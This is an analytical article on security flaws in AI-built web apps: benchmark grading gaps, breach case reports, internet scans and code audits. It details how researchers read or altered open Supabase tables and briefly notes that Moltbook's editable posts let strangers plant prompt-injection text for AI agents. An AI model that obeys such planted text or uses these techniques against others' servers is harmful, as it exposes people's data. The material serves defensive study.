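Researchers who measure how well models build apps often use the same kind of observation. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. It contains 100 plain-language descriptions of web apps, 50 of which make up the test set. A model has up to five hours to build each app from scratch, with a terminal, a browser and a Supabase database.

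Each app comes with 6 to 23 workflows, which are fixed lists of steps such as signing up, writing a post and checking that it appears in the feed. An AI agent called Browser Use, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, opens the finished app in a fresh browser session, follows the steps and judges whether each one succeeded. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. An app's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over its apps.

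None of these checks bypasses the interface. Tran and colleagues call the method "point-and-click testing". Before finalizing the workflows, they used an automated audit to flag any step that was not possible in the browser so that a person could revise it. They also compared the agent's judgements with those of human reviewers on 18 apps, and the two agreed on 86.4% of steps on average. This agreement is evidence only that the agent read the screens correctly, because the reviewers also worked only through the interface, without access to the code or the browser's console.

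Their sample app, a small social network called Zeeter, is described as letting members edit and delete only their own posts. In the workflow for this rule, one member signs up, writes a post, edits it and deletes it. No other member tries to change the post, so the workflow does not test whether the app stops members from changing each other's posts, even through the interface.

Another workflow does test a restriction. A guest who has not logged in tries to like a post, comment on it and follow its author, and each step succeeds if the app blocks the guest or asks them to sign in. A client that opens the login form whenever a guest taps Like meets this condition without sending a request, so the workflow passes whether or not the server checks permissions. It can reveal a missing server check only if the client fails to block the guest and the action goes through. Even then, the 90% threshold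 may hide the problem in a longer workflow. This one has nine steps, so it fails if any step fails, but a ten-step workflow passes with one failed step, which could be the one that tests a permission.

The grading is much better at catching the opposite mistake, where an app blocks something it should allow. Tran and colleagues classified the failed workflows of apps that had started successfully and found this mistake in 14.8% of them, most often because of faulty row-level security policies. Another 20.4% had what they label authorization issues, such as a login that did not work or a role that the tester could not obtain. None of their named categories covers apps that allowed something forbidden. A model therefore loses points for a policy that is too strict, but usually not for one that always evaluates to true. If every app's server allowed every request, most workflows would give the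 same result, and the score might rise because faulty policies would no longer block anyone.

The apps may still have authorization. The instructions tell each model to create appropriate row-level security policies and never to disable the feature, and its tools include Supabase's advisor, which reports missing policies. A capable model may well follow these instructions, but the score does not measure whether it did, and Tran and colleagues list security vulnerabilities among the things they did not evaluate.

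An AI model that tests its own app by clicking through it faces the same limit as a person. Models that used the browser more while building an app tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72, and Tran and colleagues interpret much of this browsing as self-testing. The models could also have sent direct requests from the terminal, but the published counts do not separate these from other commands.

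Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the paper, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows. By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 93.77% on the current leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026). The leaderboard still relies on point-and-click tests, so the rise is good evidence that models now build apps whose ordinary functions work, but not that the apps' servers reject unauthorized requests. Vals AI also hosts some of the sample apps for visitors to try. It tells them not to enter sensitive personal data or reuse a password, and it does not guarantee the apps' security.

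Tran and colleagues had good reason to grade through the browser. Each model organizes its app differently, and a grader that looks only at visible behaviour can treat all the apps alike. Someone writing a direct-request test in advance would not know what a model would name its tables. A grader could avoid this problem by recording the request that the client sends when a member deletes her own post, and then sending the same request for another of her posts with a different member's token.

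### Other app-building benchmarks

Benchmarks commonly grade generated apps by running them in a browser. Of those that *WebCraftBench* (2026) surveys, some use test suites, fixed sequences of actions or staged screenshots, and others have an agent work through a checklist. *WebCraftBench* measures code coverage, the share of an app's code that runs during a test, and uses it to guide an agent towards functions it has not yet tried.

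Code coverage is a good way to find untested features, but it would not reveal a missing check, because there is no code to cover. On the clinic's strict server, the line that returns 403 to a patient would never run during a click-through test. The open server lacks that line, so its coverage could be higher than the strict server's on the same test.

*VISTA* (2026), which tests how well agents build apps from visual designs, reports that *FullStack-Bench* tests the server and database as well as the interface, including the database interactions that accompany a user's actions. This can catch an app that displays "Saved" without saving anything. But in the two-server argument, the databases match after every step, so inspecting the database after permitted actions does not distinguish a strict server from an open one. To tell them apart, the test must include an action that the server should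 refuse.

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) grades 70 web tasks using fixed rules, an agent that operates the finished pages and inspects their workflows and stored state, and other AI judges. These tasks concern the front end, so the results provide little evidence about servers. The suite also has 60 security tasks, but they test skills such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware, not whether the apps an agent builds are secure.

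In *WebTestBench*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents as software testers. They used Lovable to make 100 web apps and asked the agents to write a checklist for each app and find its defects by clicking and typing. They paid special attention to rules that an app's description leaves unstated, such as that two people can't book the same meeting room at the same time. A tester can check that rule by clicking, because the interface offers both people the booking form. But if the interface never offers the wrong person a way to delete a booking, a tester can't check by clicking whether the server would refuse the deletion.

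The best agent in the study, which used GPT-5.1, found about a third of the defects, and newer models may do better. But Kong and colleagues had human annotators establish the correct answers by operating the apps. An agent could match all their answers and still miss a server that doesn't check authorization if the app's screens restrict access correctly.

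## Case reports of apps that strangers could open

Outsiders found this flaw in two live AI-built apps, Linkable and Moltbook, by sending the server requests that no screen offered, which a click-through test doesn't do. They wrote these requests using a request or key found in what the site had sent to their own browser, and the finder in each case published what the server returned. A third case, an education app, is known mainly from press reports, and its main fault is more unusual.

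### Linkable and the missing line

Linkable, an app built with Lovable, turned a person's LinkedIn profile into a website. A Lovable employee maintained it, so it was not a beginner's project. Its database, hosted by Supabase, held the details of everyone who had tried the app.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer recounts inspecting the site's network requests on March 20, 2025, and altering one of the queries. The server returned the whole `users` table, including the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer later attributed the leak to the table's lack of row-level security, correcting his initial belief that the problem was the public key he saw in the traffic. Supabase gives that key to every browser on purpose.

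Palmer worked in developer relations at Replit, which competes with Lovable, and he said so in his first email to the company. He had a commercial reason to look for faults in Lovable's apps and publicize them. That doesn't change what the server returned, and he published samples of the data with the addresses masked. But much of the account of how Lovable behaved rests on his word. He writes that Lovable denied the problem on X, then deleted its posts and took the site down, and that Linkable later came back with a $2 fee.

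| Date (2025) | Event, according to Palmer |
|---|---|
| March 20 | Palmer reads Linkable's `users` table and posts about it on X |
| March 21 | He emails Lovable about Linkable and other sites with the same fault |
| March 24 | Lovable confirms that it received the email |
| April 14 | An engineer at Palantir posts about the same fault; Palmer's side writes to Lovable again and sets a 45-day deadline |
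| April 24 | Lovable releases version 2.0, with a security scan |
| May 24 | Palmer tests Linkable again and gets in by another route |
| May 29 | Palmer's side publishes the CVE entry |

Tangermann, in *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"*, names the engineer as Daniel Asaria and reports his claim that he extracted debt amounts, home addresses and API keys from several leading Lovable sites in 47 minutes. Because Asaria did not work for Replit, his claim lends some support to Palmer's account of the wider pattern, though not of Linkable itself.

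By the May test, the data was in a table called `website_generation`, and row-level security seemed to work for logged-in users. Palmer deleted the `Authorization` line, which carried his login token, from the request. The database then treated him as a logged-out visitor and let him read everything and add records. He inserted a record for himself with `payment_status` set to "paid", which got him past the site's link to Stripe, the payment service, without paying.

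It sounds odd that a stranger could do more than a customer, but it takes only one careless policy. Suppose the clinic wants people to be able to book before they have an account, and its coding agent adds this to the policies that are already there:

```sql
create policy "Visitors can use the booking page"
on appointments for all
to anon
using (true);
```

The booking page works, and patients who log in still see only their own appointments, because this policy applies only to requests without a login. But because the policy is written `for all`, a visitor who hasn't logged in can now read, change or delete any appointment as well as add new ones.

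Palmer did not publish Linkable's policies, so this is a reconstruction. It is consistent with the sample rows he published, in which the field for the record's creator is empty, as it would be if the site took orders from people who had not logged in.

If a logged-in user sends a request without their token, the server treats them as a visitor. Anything the server permits visitors to do, it therefore permits everyone to do. For example, if the server lets visitors delete appointment 4127, another patient can delete it too, however strict the policy for patients is. No server can enforce a permissions table that allows visitors to do something it forbids patients to do.

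With the booking-page policy in place, the clinic's direct-request test would pass, because it sends the forbidden deletion with a patient's token and the database rejects it. To catch the flaw, the tester also has to send the deletion without a token.

Palmer told Linkable's owners what he had found in May. He wrote his statement soon after that test, and it does not mention a second fix.

### An education app with its login check reversed

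In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an AI-powered education app hosted on Lovable. Lovable featured the app on its Discover page, where people browse others' apps. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app had more than 100,000 views. It exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Some of its users were probably minors.

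The worst of the 16 was a login check that worked backwards: it gave anonymous users full access and blocked the ones who had logged in. In the clinic's delete function, the mistake would look like this:

```js
const caller = await authenticate(req);
if (caller) return res.sendStatus(401);   // should be: if (!caller)
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Without it, the function rejects every caller with a valid login and carries on for everyone else.

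Unlike a missing check, a reversed one breaks the app for authorized users, so ordinary use should expose it. At the clinic, the administrator would tap Delete, get an error and report it to whoever built the app.

So it is puzzling that the check lasted long enough for Khan to find it, and the press reports do not explain why it did. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* makes the general point that AI-written code may look right and work without being secure. That is a good description of an always-true policy but not of a reversed check, because this code did not work for logged-in users.

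The reversed check could have gone unnoticed in a few ways. The app's screens may never have called the faulty code for logged-in users, perhaps because they got the same data by another route. Or the client may have failed to attach the login token to its requests, so the server treated every student as logged out and let them all in. A coding agent could produce the reversed check this way: the builder complains that everyone gets "access denied", and the agent flips the condition, which makes the error disappear. The client may also have hidden the error and displayed an empty panel, which students took for an unfinished feature.

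These are all guesses, and choosing between them would require the app's code and request logs. In each, the client does something that hides the reversed check, so the 100,000 views are poor evidence that anybody tested the server.

A direct-request test would have shown the fault in two results. The stranger's request succeeds when it should fail, and the administrator's legitimate request, which the clinic's test includes as a control, is unsuccessful.

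### Moltbook, four repairs in one night

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. It drew wide attention at the end of January 2026. Its founder wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had only supplied a vision of the architecture.

Visitors saw posts, profiles and karma, a reputation score. An agent's profile showed its owner's Twitter handle but not the owner's email address. Agents could also send each other private messages.

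Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and read the JavaScript it sent to their browser. Within minutes they found the address of a Supabase project and its public key, which they note is not in itself a sign of a flaw. Without logging in, they then requested the names and API keys of three agents. The server returned the keys, although it would have returned an empty list or an error if row-level security had been on.

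To find the names of the other tables, they requested a table that didn't exist, and the error message included the name of one that did. They combined this trick with GraphQL, a second way of querying the database that can also list its contents, and found about 4.75 million exposed records. These included 1.5 million API keys for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of the conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services in plain text.

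An agent's API key works as its password. A stranger who copied one from the table could post and send messages as that agent through Moltbook's normal API. An owner check would not have stopped this, because the server would have identified the stranger as the agent. Closing the table does not disable keys that were already copied, so the site must replace them.

The database also accepted changes. Wiz's researchers rewrote the title and text of an existing post without logging in. Thousands of AI agents read the posts on Moltbook, so a stranger could have inserted text that the agents would take as instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

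Wiz published the times of the repairs, in UTC. It reported the open `agents` table at 22:06 on January 31. By 23:29 Moltbook's team had secured that table and two others, and by 00:13 four more, including the private messages. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still edit posts, and at 00:44 the team blocked that. At 00:50 the researchers found three more tables, one of them with more than 29,000 email addresses of people who had signed up for a product Moltbook was planning. The team made the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours after the report. The block on editing also prevented Wiz's researcher from restoring the post he had changed, so the team had to delete his text.

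Wiz traces the exposure to a single configuration setting, which is hard to reconcile with the four rounds of repair. Each table and each operation needs its own rule, so a team that fixes only the reported holes leaves any others open. The Moltbook team worked quickly, but outside experts told it at each stage what was still open. The owner of a small clinic would probably have stopped after the first repair, when the request that had alarmed her no longer worked.

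Moltbook also did not enforce its rule that only AI agents could post. A person could post as an "agent" by sending a simple request, and the site could not tell whether a post came from a person or an agent. It also did not limit how many agents one person could register. The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each on average. Row-level security would not have stopped people from posting as agents, because a database can check whose key a request carries but not whether a human or a model wrote the text.

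Wiz's report is strong evidence, although Wiz benefits commercially from stories like this. The report includes the requests, Moltbook's team acted on each finding, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently discovered the same misconfiguration.

### A missing owner check in Lovable's own API

A similar report from April 2026 concerns Lovable's own platform rather than an app built with it. According to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*, a researcher claimed that a free Lovable account and a few API requests were enough to read the source code, login credentials and chat histories of other people's projects. The missing owner check was in the API behind Lovable's builder. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) confirms that any user with a project's link could read the chats and code of public projects from February 3 to April 20, and says that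 private projects were never affected. Lovable had made this material open by design in its early days, withdrew the access during 2025, and then accidentally restored it in a change to its server. Researchers reported the problem from February 22 onwards, but HackerOne, which screens such reports for Lovable, closed them because Lovable's documentation still described the access as intended. The same reply from the server was correct under the old rule and a leak under the new one, and nobody could tell which from the request alone, a difficulty that Duarte and colleagues describe with shared invoices. Lovable fixed the problem within two hours of the researcher's public post and admitted that its first response had been dismissive. The Next Web counts both the April report and the education app as security incidents at Lovable, which is reasonable in a history of the company, but the April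 report is not evidence about the code that Lovable's builder writes for its users.

### Why a few cases give neither a rate nor a cause

The Linkable and Moltbook cases show that live apps built with AI tools have had this flaw, and that strangers could change data in them as well as read it. They also show that a fix can look complete but still leave strangers another way in.

These cases can't be used to estimate how common the flaw is, because of how the apps were selected and reported. Wiz examined Moltbook when it was being widely discussed, the education app was on a showcase page, and Lovable itself promoted Linkable. A researcher whose forbidden request is refused has nothing to publish, so apps that pass go unreported. It also isn't clear whether prominent apps are more or less likely than others to have the flaw. Their builders may have rushed to meet the attention and made more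 mistakes than usual, or the attention may have led someone to fix the worst mistakes early.

The cases provide even weaker evidence on whether AI authorship is to blame. Many commentators used the leak from the dating-safety app Tea as an example of the dangers of vibe coding, but Willison, who shares the general worry, was confident that vibe coding did not cause it. AI authorship is much better established for Linkable and Moltbook, but knowing that a model wrote the code does not explain why the check was missing.

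Palmer's documents contain several explanations for the exposed Lovable sites. In his first email to the company, he supposed that many users did not understand row-level security. If so, the same people might have left their tables open with any tool that expected them to set the rules. In the formal notice in April, he wrote that the policies could be lax by default unless the user asked for something stricter. That would be a problem with the builder, which Lovable could change. In a later statement, he also criticized the design in which the client connects directly to the database. Human programmers who choose that design run the same risk.

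These explanations can all be partly true. To separate them, a researcher would need to run the same tests on human-written and model-written apps with the same purpose and the same kind of database. Estimating how often apps are open is easier, since it only requires choosing the apps before knowing which ones are open. Within a day of the discovery at Linkable, Palmer and his colleague Kody Low began this work with a script that tried the same kind of altered query on 1,645 sites from Lovable's showcase.

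## Internet scans of AI-built apps

Palmer and Low took their apps from Lovable Launched, Lovable's showcase site, so they could count the apps that refused their requests as well as those that leaked data. They got the list by altering a request to the site, whose own table lacked row-level security.

Palmer's statement describes what their script did with each app. It opened the home page, recorded the requests that the page sent to other servers, and repeated each one in a form that asked for all the data at that address. Suppose the clinic's home page introduces three of its doctors:

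```
GET /rest/v1/doctors?select=name,photo&limit=3
```

The script would have sent this instead, with the same public key:

```
GET /rest/v1/doctors?select=*
```

If the table also has a column for the doctors' private phone numbers, the reply may include them, although no page displays them.

The scan finished on March 21, 2025. It found 303 endpoints (addresses where a server answers requests) that Palmer judged to have inadequate row-level security. They belonged to 170 of the 1,645 apps (10.3%).

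Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that all 170 apps let anyone see information about their users. Palmer claims less in his statement. His examples include tables called `users`, `transactions` and `subscriptions`, but he doesn't say that he found personal data in every app or that he excluded tables meant to be public. If the clinic's `doctors` table held only names and photos, the altered request would still return the whole table without causing harm.

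Palmer's examples include two server functions, `get-google-maps-token` and `refresh-ebay-token`, as well as tables. Row-level security doesn't control who can call a server function, so if a stranger shouldn't have the eBay token, the function's own code is missing a check. The Google Maps token may not be a fault at all, since a browser often needs such a key to draw a map. The 303 is therefore better read as a count of addresses that answered a stranger's request than as a count of missing policies.

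The script also could have missed many exposed tables because it scanned only home pages and never logged in. The clinic's home page has no reason to request appointments, so the script would have missed an appointments table that was open to the whole internet.

### What Lovable apps send before anyone logs in

In November 2026, the German security firm Crissy Field ran a much larger scan with the business newspaper Handelsblatt, searching for Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, the firm found 159,041 projects, of which 34,545 ran on Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in. The researchers could read email addresses in more than 10,500 tables across 7,403 sites. They sent only read requests, using each page's public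 key.

The 24,664 sites make up 71% of the projects on Supabase. Many websites need to make some data available without a login. If a restaurant keeps its menu in a database, for example, the database has to send it to anyone who visits the site. The same is true of a shop's prices and a clinic's opening hours. The 24,664 therefore includes both sites that publish a menu and sites that leak their customers' orders, and it is not clear from the total how many there are of each.

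Email addresses are a better sign of trouble, because few owners would knowingly publish their customers' addresses. The 7,403 sites are 30% of those that sent records, but 30% is not a confirmed leak rate. In the clinic's app, for example, an email address in an open table might belong to a patient. It might also be the front desk's address, which the clinic prints on its contact page, or the address of an invented patient whom a coding agent added as sample data. A program can quickly search 10,500 tables for email addresses, but to confirm a leak, a person has to read the records, work out whom they describe and find out whether the owner meant to publish them.

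A search for email addresses can also miss a leak. A publicly readable table of appointments with names, times and reasons for the visit, but no email addresses, would not add to the 7,403.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The same 7,403 sites are 21% of the Lovable projects on Supabase and 4.7% of all Lovable projects in the scan. For the clinic's owner, whose app keeps its data in Supabase, the 21% is the most relevant of the three figures, because the 4.7% includes many projects with no sign of a Supabase database and the 30% leaves out apps whose databases returned nothing to a stranger.

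Some of the exposed data is very unlikely to have been published on purpose. One service provider's database held more than 1,000 passport records, with nationalities and expiry dates. A lifestyle forum exposed more than 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles, and a property manager exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about tenants. These cases are good evidence that some Lovable apps have serious leaks, but because they were selected as the worst, they can't show what share of the 7,403 were like them.

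Cybernews does not distinguish between these levels of evidence. It calls the overall result "devastating" and says that more than 7,000 sites exposed personal data to anyone who opened them. A reader could easily conclude that 24,664 apps had leaked data.

The sample is large, but it covers only about 0.3% of Lovable's projects. Cybernews gives Lovable's own count as more than 50 million, with 1.2 million new ones a week. Common Crawl can only archive pages that its crawler finds and can open, so private projects and forgotten drafts are probably rarer there than among Lovable's projects as a whole. That may be acceptable for this purpose, since a draft that nobody uses holds no patient data.

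### Supabase sites, whoever wrote them

UpGuard, another security company, started from the database service instead of the builder. According to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, UpGuard's researchers gathered about 300,000 domains linked to Supabase. They found them through BuiltWith, a service that identifies the technology behind websites, and through JavaScript files from sites in the Chrome UX Report, Google's data on sites that Chrome users visit. They then tried to read a table called `users` on each domain. The press reported in September 2026 that they had found readable tables in 16,326 databases. More than half of these databases showed signs of personal data, and a smaller share held passwords or login tokens.

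Scanning for a table named `users` filters out most menus and opening hours, because a table with that name is seldom meant to be public. It can also miss a lot, since apps may store data about people under other names. The clinic uses `profiles` and `staff`, so a scan for `users` alone would find nothing there.

Dividing 16,326 databases by 300,000 domains gives about 5%. This figure is rough because several domains can share one database, and some domains may have shown traces of Supabase without using it.

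According to Clubic, the developers of some of the open databases had turned on row-level security but written bad policies, or had treated the public key as if it were a secret.

UpGuard also looked at some databases closely. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) describes one from a valet parking service in the northeastern United States, which held number plates, tipping histories and free-text notes for more than 100,000 customers. Another belonged to an African government's consulate in France and held records on 25,000 people, including which emergency housing each of them lived in. Like Crissy Field's worst finds, each case is convincing on its own but is weak evidence about the other 16,000 databases.

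Press reports disagree on whether UpGuard's scan concerns AI-built apps. Clubic quotes the researchers as saying that AI coding agents created all the sites. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) says the researchers stress that AI did not necessarily build all the affected systems. Origo's version fits the method better, because signs of Supabase on a website don't show whether AI wrote its code.

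Clubic adds that developers now create more than 60% of new Supabase databases with the help of AI. Even if people with and without AI help left their tables open equally often, most of the open tables in new databases would come from AI-assisted projects. A list of leaks made up mostly of AI-built apps therefore wouldn't show that AI had made a leak more likely.

Clubic also mentions a much smaller scan by Modern Pentest, a penetration-testing firm. The firm reported that 28% of 107 Lovable-built startups from the incubator Y Combinator, or about 30 companies, exposed personal data. Y Combinator startups are unusual in their funding and ambition.

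### Apps that a search engine can find

RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, used a simpler method. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host users' apps on the companies' own domains, so the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other search terms. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* reported in May 2026 that they had found more than 5,000 apps with virtually no security, about 40% of which exposed sensitive data.

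The 40% is the share of about 5,000 corporate-looking assets that held sensitive data, though some reports make this unclear. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which summarizes RedAccess's own report, gives the most complete breakdown. RedAccess found more than 380,000 publicly accessible assets, about 5,000 of which looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those 5,000 held sensitive data. WIRED also gives the number with sensitive data as close to 2,000 of the 5,000. Futurism repeats the 40% without making clear what it is a share of. Axios says that about 5,000 of the 380,000 assets contained sensitive corporate data, which would be more than double WIRED's number. It appears to have applied the description of the 2,000 to all 5,000.

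The 40% is a share of about 5,000 apps that the researchers had already selected. The roughly 2,000 apps with sensitive data are about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets. Neither percentage measures how often AI-built apps are insecure. The 5,000 could not include any app that was properly closed to outsiders, and the share of insecure apps can't be calculated without a count of those closed apps.

There is also no count of apps with no login at all. WIRED says that many of the 5,000 opened for anyone who found the address, while others had only a trivial barrier, such as a sign-in that accepted any email address. Saying that 5,000 apps had no login would therefore overstate the finding.

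Most of what RedAccess found is a different fault from the clinic's, because the data is on the ordinary screens. An app that accepts any email address does check who is logged in, but any stranger can sign up and see the same screens. RedAccess could find both kinds without sending altered requests. Its scan is evidence that people publish internal tools carelessly, but it provides little evidence about apps that hide data in the interface and leave it open on the server.

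RedAccess contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that data had been exposed. Owners know whether the records are real and whether they were supposed to be public, so their confirmation is stronger evidence than a researcher's reading of the records, but it covers only a small part of the 2,000 apps. WIRED verified that several apps were online and open but could not confirm that their data was as real or as sensitive as it looked. Base44's parent company said that two examples WIRED passed on to Base44 appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data.

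### The scans side by side

| Scan | Sample | What the researchers requested | What counted | Result | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 showcased Lovable apps | The home page's own requests, altered to ask for everything | An endpoint with inadequate row-level security, in Palmer's judgement | 303 endpoints in 170 apps (10.3%) | Two employees of Replit, a competitor |
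| RedAccess, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets from four platforms | Ordinary pages, found through search engines | Almost no protection, then apparently sensitive data | About 5,000 corporate-looking apps, about 2,000 with sensitive data | A security firm |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains linked to Supabase | A table called `users` | A database with readable tables | 16,326 databases, over half with signs of personal data | A security firm |
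| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 159,041 Lovable projects, 34,545 on Supabase | Read requests with the page's public key | Records sent without a login, then readable email addresses | 24,664 sites sent records, 7,403 with email addresses | A security firm, with Handelsblatt |

The press accounts name no outside funder for any of the scans, so the companies presumably paid for them themselves. All of them had a commercial reason to look for security problems. Axios reports that RedAccess came across the apps while doing research for its customers on employees' unauthorized use of AI tools. Crissy Field concludes that an expert should review access permissions before an app handles confidential data, which is sensible advice, but security firms sell such reviews. These commercial interests don't make the counts false, but they may well affect which number goes into the headline.

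The results don't form a trend either. Palmer's 10% figure from 2025 and the 30% figure from Crissy Field's 2026 scan are both for Lovable apps, but the researchers chose the apps differently, sent different requests and counted different things. Lovable's apps could have become safer between 2025 and 2026 even though the second figure is higher.

### What a visitor without a login can't find out

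The scans looked at apps as an outsider sees them, mostly without logging in. Here is what a scan of that kind would make of five versions of the clinic's app:

| The clinic's settings | What the scan receives | What is really exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public opening hours, appointments closed | Opening hours | Nothing private |
| An open table of invented patients | Names and email addresses | Nothing private yet |
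| Appointments open to everyone, but no page requests them before login | Nothing, unless the scan tries the right table name | Every appointment, to anyone |
| Appointments open to any logged-in user | No rows | Every appointment, to anyone who signs up |
| Patients limited to their own appointments, but able to change their own role | No rows | Every appointment, to any patient who becomes an administrator |

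A careless scan would count the opening hours and the invented patients as leaks and could report the three dangerous apps as safe.

Researchers could find some of what they miss by signing up for an account, as MrBruh's scanner did with the Firebase projects of Android apps. That would reveal tables open to any logged-in user. It would help much less in finding data open to the wrong roles, because the scanner has no record of who is supposed to see what. For example, letting a new user read other people's bookings would be a leak at a clinic but normal for a tennis club's court calendar.

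None of the four scans measured how many apps let a stranger change or delete data. Palmer added a record to Linkable, but that was a single app, and trying the same thing on thousands of apps would damage other people's data. Sending a request to delete a row that doesn't exist is harmless but reveals very little, because the database reports success whether a policy hid the row or the row was never there.

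Since a scan can err in both directions, its result is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Let *p* be the share of apps that really leak, *s* the share of those that the scan catches, and *f* the share of sound apps that it flags by mistake. The share of apps that it reports, *r*, is then

*r* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), provided that *s* is greater than *f*.

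For Palmer and Low, *r* is 0.103. If their script caught every leaking app but also flagged 5% of the apps that didn't leak, the true share of leaking apps would be 5.6%. If it flagged only leaking apps but caught just a fifth of them, because the rest kept their data behind a login page, the true share would be 52%. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, but neither pair is absurd, and the published results don't rule them out.

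A bigger sample doesn't help with this problem. Crissy Field examined about a hundred times as many projects as Palmer and Low, but the same two numbers in the formula are unknown for its scan. To estimate them, researchers would have to draw a random sample of both flagged and unflagged apps and examine each one with its owner. That would be slow and would depend on the owners' cooperation, but examining a few hundred apps this way would be more useful than scanning another hundred thousand home pages.

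### No comparison with apps written by people

None of the scans has a comparison group of apps that people wrote without AI. UpGuard's scan came closest, because its 300,000 domains probably include many such apps, but the published comparisons are by region and type of business, not by whether AI wrote the code. According to Clubic, UpGuard's researchers found better practice among European developers and attributed this to data protection law.

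The UpGuard and Crissy Field scans are not directly comparable because they counted different things. UpGuard found readable tables on roughly 5% of Supabase sites in general, whereas 71% of the Lovable projects on Supabase that Crissy Field scanned sent records to a stranger. But UpGuard requested a table that is normally private, while Crissy Field's figure includes data meant to be public, such as menus and price lists. That difference could produce a large gap even if Lovable's apps were no worse than others.

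The human-written group probably has leaks too. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that letting users connect directly to a database is risky: "You can do it correctly. The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low." He prefers a design in which the app works out what a user may see and fetches only that. If Stamos is right, human programmers who let the browser query Supabase should often get it wrong too. Speaking to WIRED, RedAccess co-founder Dor Zvi compared the exposed apps to the Amazon S3 storage buckets that companies such as Verizon accidentally left open in earlier years.

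Comparing AI-built apps fairly with human-written ones is hard mainly because a running website seldom shows which kind it is. Its source code history sometimes does, and the code also contains the policies for logged-in users, which an outside scan can't read.

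## Code audits of deployed apps

Deng and colleagues audited the source code of 200 AI-written apps that were live on the public internet. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies in this field, cites the audit as evidence that most such apps have at least one vulnerability.

### How the researchers identified AI-written apps

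Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that the tools leave in projects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its settings in a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable puts its name in a web page's metadata. The search found 74,800 projects with one of these traces. The researchers removed tutorials, very small and very large projects, and projects with almost no documentation, which left 37,962.

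A `.claude` folder shows only that somebody used Claude Code at some point. To find apps that AI had built from the start, the researchers checked each project's commits, where Claude Code often lists Claude as a co-author. They kept only projects in which AI had written the first commit and nearly all of the other commits and lines of code.

The paper has two versions, which define "nearly all" differently and report different results:

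| | At least 90% AI-written | More than 85% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that met the threshold | 9,041 | 10,517 |
| Deployed apps audited | 200 | 200 |
| Vulnerabilities | 1,186 | 1,471 |
| Apps with at least one vulnerability | 91% | 90% |
| Broken access control | 339 findings in 64% of apps | 530 findings in 75.5% of apps |
| Access-control findings in server code | 261 | 439 |
| Vulnerabilities put down to unstated rules | 658 (55.5%) | 646 (43.9%) |

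Both versions rank broken access control as the largest category and place most of these faults in server code, but the share of apps with an access-control fault differs between them by more than 11 percentage points. A random sample of 200 apps has a margin of error of about 7 points anyway, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than roughly two thirds to three quarters of apps.

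The version with the 85% threshold also attributes some unsigned commits to the AI if their messages start with an emoji, use tidy bullet lists or are unusually detailed. Some people write like that, so a few human commits were probably included. A bigger uncertainty is who directed the AI, because a signed commit looks the same whether a clinic owner accepted whatever Claude wrote or an experienced engineer read every line. The audit is therefore evidence about AI-written apps in general, not specifically about apps made by beginners.

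It also covers only open-source projects, so it would miss an app that a clinic owner builds in Lovable without publishing the code. It isn't clear which way this skews the result. People who publish and document their code may know more about security than the clinic owner does, or they may be sharing hobby projects that they would never trust with real patients.

### From raw reports to confirmed vulnerabilities

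The version with the 85% threshold gives a count for every stage of the audit. The researchers randomly selected their 200 apps from 1,170 web apps with a working public address, then ran four automated audits on each. To catch flaws that a single model or set of instructions would miss, they used two agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, and gave each agent two sets of security instructions.

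The audits produced 9,353 reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 merged the duplicates and discarded reports that matched a list of exclusions, leaving 1,934. One exclusion covers checks missing from the app's code when row-level security in the database makes up for them, which is sensible because the database is part of the server. Another covers controls left out on purpose, which is harder to apply because the model has to infer what the owner intended.

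Another agent then looked for a way to exploit each remaining flaw and tried a harmless request against the live site. Because the request has to be harmless, this direct-request test can show that a stranger can read a record, but not that they can delete one. This stage left 1,513 candidates.

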